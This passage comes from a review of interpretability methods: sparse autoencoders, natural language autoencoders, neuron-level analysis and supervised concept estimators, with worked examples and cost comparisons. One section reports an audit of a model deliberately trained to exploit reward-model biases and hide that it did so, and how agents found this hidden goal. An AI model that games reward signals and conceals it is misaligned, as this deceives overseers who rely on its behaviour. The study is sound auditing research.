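separately for players, films, cities and songs. They then chose the unit whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so that it had to work for all of them. This unit fired on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". They found a unit for known names in the same way, with the sign reversed.

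Adding the direction for unknown names made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The autoencoder had processed activations only from the base model, before chat training, so the chat model seems to have reused a distinction that already existed in the base model. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

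The researchers labelled the names as known or unknown before they searched for units, so the concept was an input by the definition of Peng and colleagues, although the researchers present the units as a discovery. Taking the difference in means between the two groups would have been an obvious alternative. They could not have specified beforehand that one unit would work for players, films, cities and songs, or that it would affect refusals.

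### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in text directly, without the separate naming step that SAE units need. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. As in an SAE, training minimises the squared reconstruction error. The description replaces an SAE's list of active units, and nobody supplies a concept or question.

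The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable. In some early experiments they turned into gibberish even though the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text, written by another model, and added a penalty to discourage the verbaliser from changing too much. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced that figure only slightly, so the descriptions probably don't contain much hidden code.

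Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to investigate this behaviour. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, appeared in the prompt. In five transcripts, each answered in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

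The researchers suspected that someone had translated some of the training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. As with the headlines, the method only had to suggest an explanation that they could check elsewhere.

This kind of checking is essential because NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, one description cited a historical source that the text did not mention. The descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about specific details, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more often true.

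Another worry is that the verbaliser, as a language model, may infer things that the activation does not contain, for example by guessing the surrounding text and commenting on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning three versions of each of four models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". Verbalisers trained on the original models named the concealed word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. The three versions of each model processed the same prompt, so guessing from the prompt cannot explain why the descriptions named different words.

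*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also supports the method. In one of its tasks, the model Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. It answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself, with almost all of 32 wordings of the questions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that NLAs can also work, without being retrained, on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model.

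*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a more basic objection, arguing that training for reconstruction does not itself make the result interpretable. Researchers have to establish interpretability afterwards, as they do for SAE units. The evidence from secret words and native languages helps, but it concerns what the activations contain. Interventions provide stronger evidence that the model uses this information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of the rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making matching changes, then converted the original and edited versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

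### A discovery task on which SAEs did not help

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs and SAEs in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden flaw. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The developers then trained the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting reward model biases.

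The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on general text without the invented documents. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause even without access to the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably improve the agents' success in any of the tests. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting reward models. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents.

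The NLA had an advantage because its two halves started as copies of the audited model, and so had already learned from the invented documents. The results also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

This is a problem for the distinction between known and unknown concepts. The agents did not know what they were looking for, so the SAE should have been useful. It failed because its dictionary had no feature for the concept that mattered, and SAEs can fail on given concepts for the same reason. There are also exceptions in which SAEs worked on given concepts. Baker removed objects named in advance from generated images, and Ferrando and colleagues controlled refusals with a unit chosen by labels.

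The distinction also doesn't by itself explain why SAEs do poorly on given concepts. Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to the information that an SAE loses. They attribute the steering results to language models being trained to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat. The loss of information affects discovery too, because a researcher cannot find a concept that is missing from the SAE's code.

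The distinction does explain why the same imperfect dictionary can be more useful for discovery. When researchers already have a concept, they can use labels or a prompt instead, and the SAE's errors count directly against it. They have fewer alternatives when looking for concepts nobody specified, and they can check each suggestion later. The comparison with principal components on headlines, reviews and speeches supports this explanation, but the audit shows that it holds only if the dictionary contains the relevant concept.

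### The case for the model's own neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because individual neurons, the hidden units in a model's MLP blocks, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Superposition was the leading explanation. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence and could study most neurons directly. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis.

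Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained an improved version with the same size and data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. With less capacity, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated concepts.

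Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting the positive and negative ends of a neuron separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The essay attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

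*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret, matter relatively little for the model's predictions.

The researchers had AI agents experiment on the neurons and describe them. A language model given a neuron's description could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a text. This test is fairly easy, because the texts on which the neuron did not fire were random, and few random texts resemble the ones that activate it. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. The predicted values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage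 from switching the neuron off.

If these results hold up, neurons avoid several of the problems with SAEs. They don't depend on a random seed or a choice of dictionary size, because they are part of the model. But researchers still have to name them, so someone studying a given concept would have to search through them, as with SAE units. Even if each neuron has a single function, a concept such as breakfast may be spread over many neurons.

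Two other studies are relevant to whether a second dictionary is necessary. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE units were no better on average than the plain entries of an activation at locating a variable. In hypothesis generation, Movva and colleagues found that SAE units produced many more significant hypotheses than the plain entries of the text vectors. Neither study used MLP neurons, which may be easier to interpret than those entries. Running the procedure of Movva and colleagues on neurons would test Goodfire's claim more directly.

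## What each approach costs and how the two are combined

A model already has neurons, but someone has to train a sparse autoencoder. Supervised estimators don't need a dictionary, but they need labels for every concept. Which approach takes less work therefore depends mostly on how many concepts a researcher wants to study.

### Labels and computing time

Studying a single concept can require few labels. Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 labelled prompts, while the classifiers for harmful requests were trained on 4,046. Language models can now do much of the labelling. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to label up to 1,000 images per concept, which cost 14 cents and took about two minutes for each concept. Naming a concept cost another 2 cents. At these prices, the 2,648 concepts in the largest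 experiment cost about 420 dollars. Showing the model 25 images at a time saved money but made the labels slightly less accurate.

Once the examples are labelled, computing a difference in means takes one pass of them through the model. Training an SAE takes longer, and the time varies widely. The language-model SAEs in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* each took about 24 hours on one GPU. Collections that cover many layers of a model take far more computation. Each SAE in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection for the Gemma 2 models, processed between 4 and 16 billion tokens. Google DeepMind (2024) put the total at about 15 per cent of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, plus about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. The successor for Gemma 3 required about 110 petabytes of storage, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

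Google DeepMind released both collections, so other researchers can use them without training their own. A dictionary works for only one model and usually one layer, but it can serve any number of concepts, although each match still needs some labels or a description. A set of labels covers only one concept but can be used with any model that can process the same texts. Training an SAE to study a single known concept is therefore not worthwhile, but the cost of training hardly matters to someone who has a ready-made dictionary and wants to study a thousand concepts.

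### Wrong categories, rare concepts and "not found"

Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, summarise the trade-off as one between control and scale, in which supervision fixes what each concept means but unsupervised methods leave users to work it out. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, object that anyone who picks the concepts beforehand assumes that the network represents them. For example, De Santis and colleagues found that language models prompted for concepts to classify photographs of skin lesions produced "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show.

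A list of concepts can also be sensible but too short. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottleneck models, which classify an image using only their predictions of labelled concepts. One dataset had 158 classes of object but labels for only 40 parts. Models restricted to yes-or-no predictions got 98 per cent of the parts right but only 9 or 10 per cent of the objects, while an ordinary network got 77 per cent of the objects right. Even a classifier given the correct parts reached only about 12 per cent. Models that passed on graded scores reached 71 to 75 per cent. Their scores must therefore have carried information about the object beyond which parts were present, which researchers call leakage.

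Rare concepts are easier for supervised methods because a researcher can collect examples. An SAE can learn a rare concept only if the concept appears often enough in the training data, and even then the unit for it may be discarded. De Santis and colleagues discard rarely active units as long as this lowers a measure of the network's performance by no more than about 1 per cent. That is reasonable if the aim is average accuracy, but it could easily remove a unit for a rare disease.

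Both approaches need extra work before a researcher can report "not found". A supervised estimator always produces a direction. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) proves that if no linear classifier can detect a property, the vectors computed from its class averages shrink to zero as the amount of data grows. With little data, they can still be long. Suppose activations have 2,304 dimensions, each with variance 1, and the two classes don't differ. With 50 examples per class, the expected squared length of the difference in means is 2,304 × 2/50 ≈ 92, so the vector has a length of almost 10. The researcher therefore has to test the direction on new examples. If it performs no better than chance, the researcher can report "not found" for that estimator at that layer.

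Zhang and colleagues point out that an SAE may contain information about a concept even if no unit is active on every example of it, so a failed search through the units does not show that the information is missing.

### Discovering concepts and then naming them

One way to combine the approaches is to discover the concepts without labels and use labels afterwards. In 2024, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Discover-then-Name*, built a concept bottleneck model in this order, using CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into the same space:

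1. Train an SAE on CLIP's activations for a large collection of images, without labels.
2. Name each unit after the word, out of 20,000 common English words, whose CLIP vector has the highest cosine similarity with the unit's output direction.
3. Freeze the SAE and train a sparse linear classifier on its units, using the labels of the classification task.

The classifier might then recognise a ball pit from the units "colourful", "spheres" and "fence". Rao and colleagues used the same frozen SAE for four datasets and trained only a new final classifier for each.

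The second step always returns a name, because some word is always nearest. People who judged the results found that units whose directions were close to their word tended to respond to one recognisable thing, while many of the others did not. The names also depend on the vocabulary. Two units were named "bridges", though one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave each unit the right name, while removing "bridges" led to names such as "prague" and "lisbon".

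Rao and colleagues also checked the units against a set of labelled scene attributes. They measured how many labels the predicted and correct sets shared, as a percentage of all labels in either set. The named units scored 18.3, while querying CLIP with each attribute's name scored 22.0. For concepts that the researcher can already name, discovering units first didn't improve the results in this test.

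Schrodi and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation instead of an SAE and train a classifier that selects a few concepts for each image. On ImageNet, their method used an average of 21 of 3,000 concepts per image and reached 79.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.9 per cent for the original network. In later work, *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model to name each SAE concept from its top images, and *AnyBottle* (2026) keeps only the concepts needed to reproduce another model's behaviour.

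### Labelling what was discovered

The third step above uses task labels, such as "ball pit", so nothing tests whether the unit called "spheres" detects spheres. De Santis and colleagues treat a name as only a hypothesis about what a unit does, so they label images for each named concept and train new detectors on the network's own activations. The SAE supplies the list of concepts and helps to select images for labelling, but it isn't part of the finished model.

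GPT-4.1 names each unit using ten images that activate it and ten that don't, five of which closely resemble the activating images. Units with nearly identical names are merged into one concept. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the resulting classifiers when about five concepts account for 95 per cent of a class's score.

| Source of the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
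| None (original network) | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Language model, detected with CLIP | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| Language model, labelled by an object detector | 69.1 | 64.6 | too costly |
| SAE on CLIP, named by nearest word | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |
| SAE on the original network, named, labelled and re-estimated | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |

The gap between the last two rows doesn't measure the benefit of labelling alone, because the methods also use different networks. The accuracies also don't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words, accuracy was clearly lower with three to five concepts per decision but about the same with ten or more.

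Their labels are also not fully independent of the units. While labelling, GPT-4.1 saw the 25 images that activated the unit most strongly, so it may have judged whether an image resembled those 25 instead of whether it showed the named concept. An annotator who sees only the description would provide a stricter test.

Errors are possible even with independent labels. Most of the supervised bird models that Alshami and colleagues tested predicted labelled attributes with 95 or 96 per cent accuracy. But when one attribute in a picture was replaced by another, the models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 per cent of the time, which is below chance. They had probably learned which attributes go with which species. A re-estimated concept therefore needs to be tested on edited inputs, just as a discovered one does.

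### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

When an SAE does badly on a given concept, either the SAE or the activations may be at fault. Makelov and colleagues separate the two by first building a dictionary from labels. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They labelled each sentence with three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the names appear. The vector for each value of an attribute is the average activation for sentences with that value, minus the overall average. An activation is then approximately

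average + vector(repeated name is John) + vector(other name is Mary) + vector(Mary comes first)

An edit changes Mary to Anna by subtracting the vector for Mary and adding the vector for Anna. More than 80 per cent of the time, such edits led to the same answer as inserting the activation from a real sentence about Anna. This figure excludes edits to the repeated name, where making no change often gave the right result. A sparse dictionary that controls these attributes therefore exists, and an SAE that can't control them has failed to learn it.

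Adding or removing up to six units in SAEs trained on sentences of this kind could change the order and, to a small extent, the other name. With SAEs trained on general text, this often took 32 or more units, and the results were no better than with SAEs trained on the task with random, fixed output directions. Yet many units had clear interpretations, both in the SAEs trained on these sentences and in those trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better-tuned ones might perform better.

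The yardstick also showed why the SAEs missed some concepts. In one part of the model, the repeated name and the other name affected the answer about equally, but the SAEs learned units for many of the other names and few of the repeated ones. The vectors for the other names were slightly longer. When the researchers shortened them, the SAEs began to learn units for the repeated names. An SAE can miss a concept that the model uses just because another concept in the same activation has a slightly longer vector.

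This kind of comparison favours the attributes that people chose. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that it could undervalue an SAE that describes the same computation in other terms, so in their editing test they count any units that produce the right change, whatever those units represent.

### Sparse autoencoders trained with labels

One can reserve a unit for a concept during training instead of searching for one afterwards. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) add a term to the SAE's loss that pushes a chosen unit towards 1 when the concept is labelled as present and towards 0 when it is labelled as absent. The other units only have to help with reconstruction. The researchers were motivated by an ordinary SAE for Llama 3, in which the best unit for a concept had an accuracy of 0.75. Without that unit, the next best still reached 0.70, so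 the concept was spread over several units. They report that the reserved units improved both detection and steering for toxicity, writing style and private information.

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE without labels, then added the labels. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about 1,000 invented people and reserved units for six relations, such as birth date and university. One new loss term ties each relation to its unit, another discourages the free units from carrying the same information, and a third requires the reserved units to predict the answer.

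In the best layer, the right unit was the most active for every test question with familiar wording and for 91 per cent of those with new wording. Adding the direction for "university" during a question about a birth date could make the model name the person's university instead. Such swaps succeeded 85 per cent of the time in the detailed results, though the abstract gives 94.8 per cent. Without the term that separates reserved from free units, the success rate was 5 per cent.

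Leaving out the unsupervised stage hardly changed how well the reserved units matched their relations, but it raised the reconstruction error by about 60 per cent. The match therefore came almost entirely from the labels. Yang and colleagues caution that it results from the training and need not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the relations. On harder questions, steering with their units worked better than steering with the weights of a linear probe. Those weights are trained to detect a concept rather than to steer the model, so a difference in means would have been a fairer comparison.

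Several related designs introduce concepts at different points. *Concept-SAE* (2025) supervises both whether a concept is present in an image and where it appears. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) prunes a trained SAE and adds the concepts a user requests. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) drops the encoder and specifies in advance which concepts each input contains. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between paired inputs in which only some concepts vary.

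All of these designs give up some of the dictionary's reusability, since a new concept requires more training.

### An unexpected cue, step by step

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to use each once, separately. Suppose a company has a classifier that marks customers' emails as urgent, and we want to know whether it relies on anything it shouldn't. The numbers in this example are invented.

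In the discovery step, we train an SAE on the classifier's activations and look for units that predict its decisions. One unit fires on 11 per cent of emails. The classifier marks 35 per cent of these as urgent, compared with 24 per cent of the rest. Something in the activations is therefore correlated with the decision, but we don't know what it represents.

To name the unit, a language model compares emails that activate it with similar ones that don't, and produces the label "ends with a line saying that it was sent from a phone". This label is still a guess based on a few examples.

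**Labelling.** Annotators who can't see the unit's activations mark 2,000 new emails, chosen at random, for such a line. We set half of them aside for testing, and 200 of these 1,000 emails have the line. The unit fires on 110, and 90 of those have it, which gives a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.45. The unit's name fits, but it misses more than half of the cases. The classifier marks 76 of the 200 emails with the line as urgent (38 per cent) and 176 of the other 800 (22 per cent). The cue itself therefore accompanies the decision in new data, and the gap is 16 percentage points, not the 11 estimated from the unit.

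We re-estimate the direction on the other half of the emails by deleting the line wherever it occurs and averaging the resulting changes in the activations. This is a difference in means with everything except the line held constant. If scores along this direction separate the test emails with the line from those without it, the layer encodes whether the line is present, including in emails where the SAE unit missed it. The direction no longer depends on the SAE, but we still don't know whether the classifier uses it.

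We intervene by deleting the line from the 200 test emails, and the number marked as urgent falls from 76 (38 per cent) to 52 (26 per cent). The line therefore causes 12 of the 16 points. The other 4 must come from something else about these emails, such as their length or subject. If the deletion had changed nothing, the line would only have been correlated with the real cause.

Finally, we restore the line and subtract the estimated vector from the activations. If the model then marks 54 emails as urgent, and subtracting a random vector of the same length leaves the number near 76, the estimated vector accounts for almost all of the line's effect. If subtracting the estimated vector changed little, the line would have to act through some other part of the activation or another layer.

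When the company retrains its classifier, the SAE and the vector will be out of date. The 2,000 labelled emails will still be usable, so the company can start by re-estimating the vector when it checks the new classifier for the same cue.
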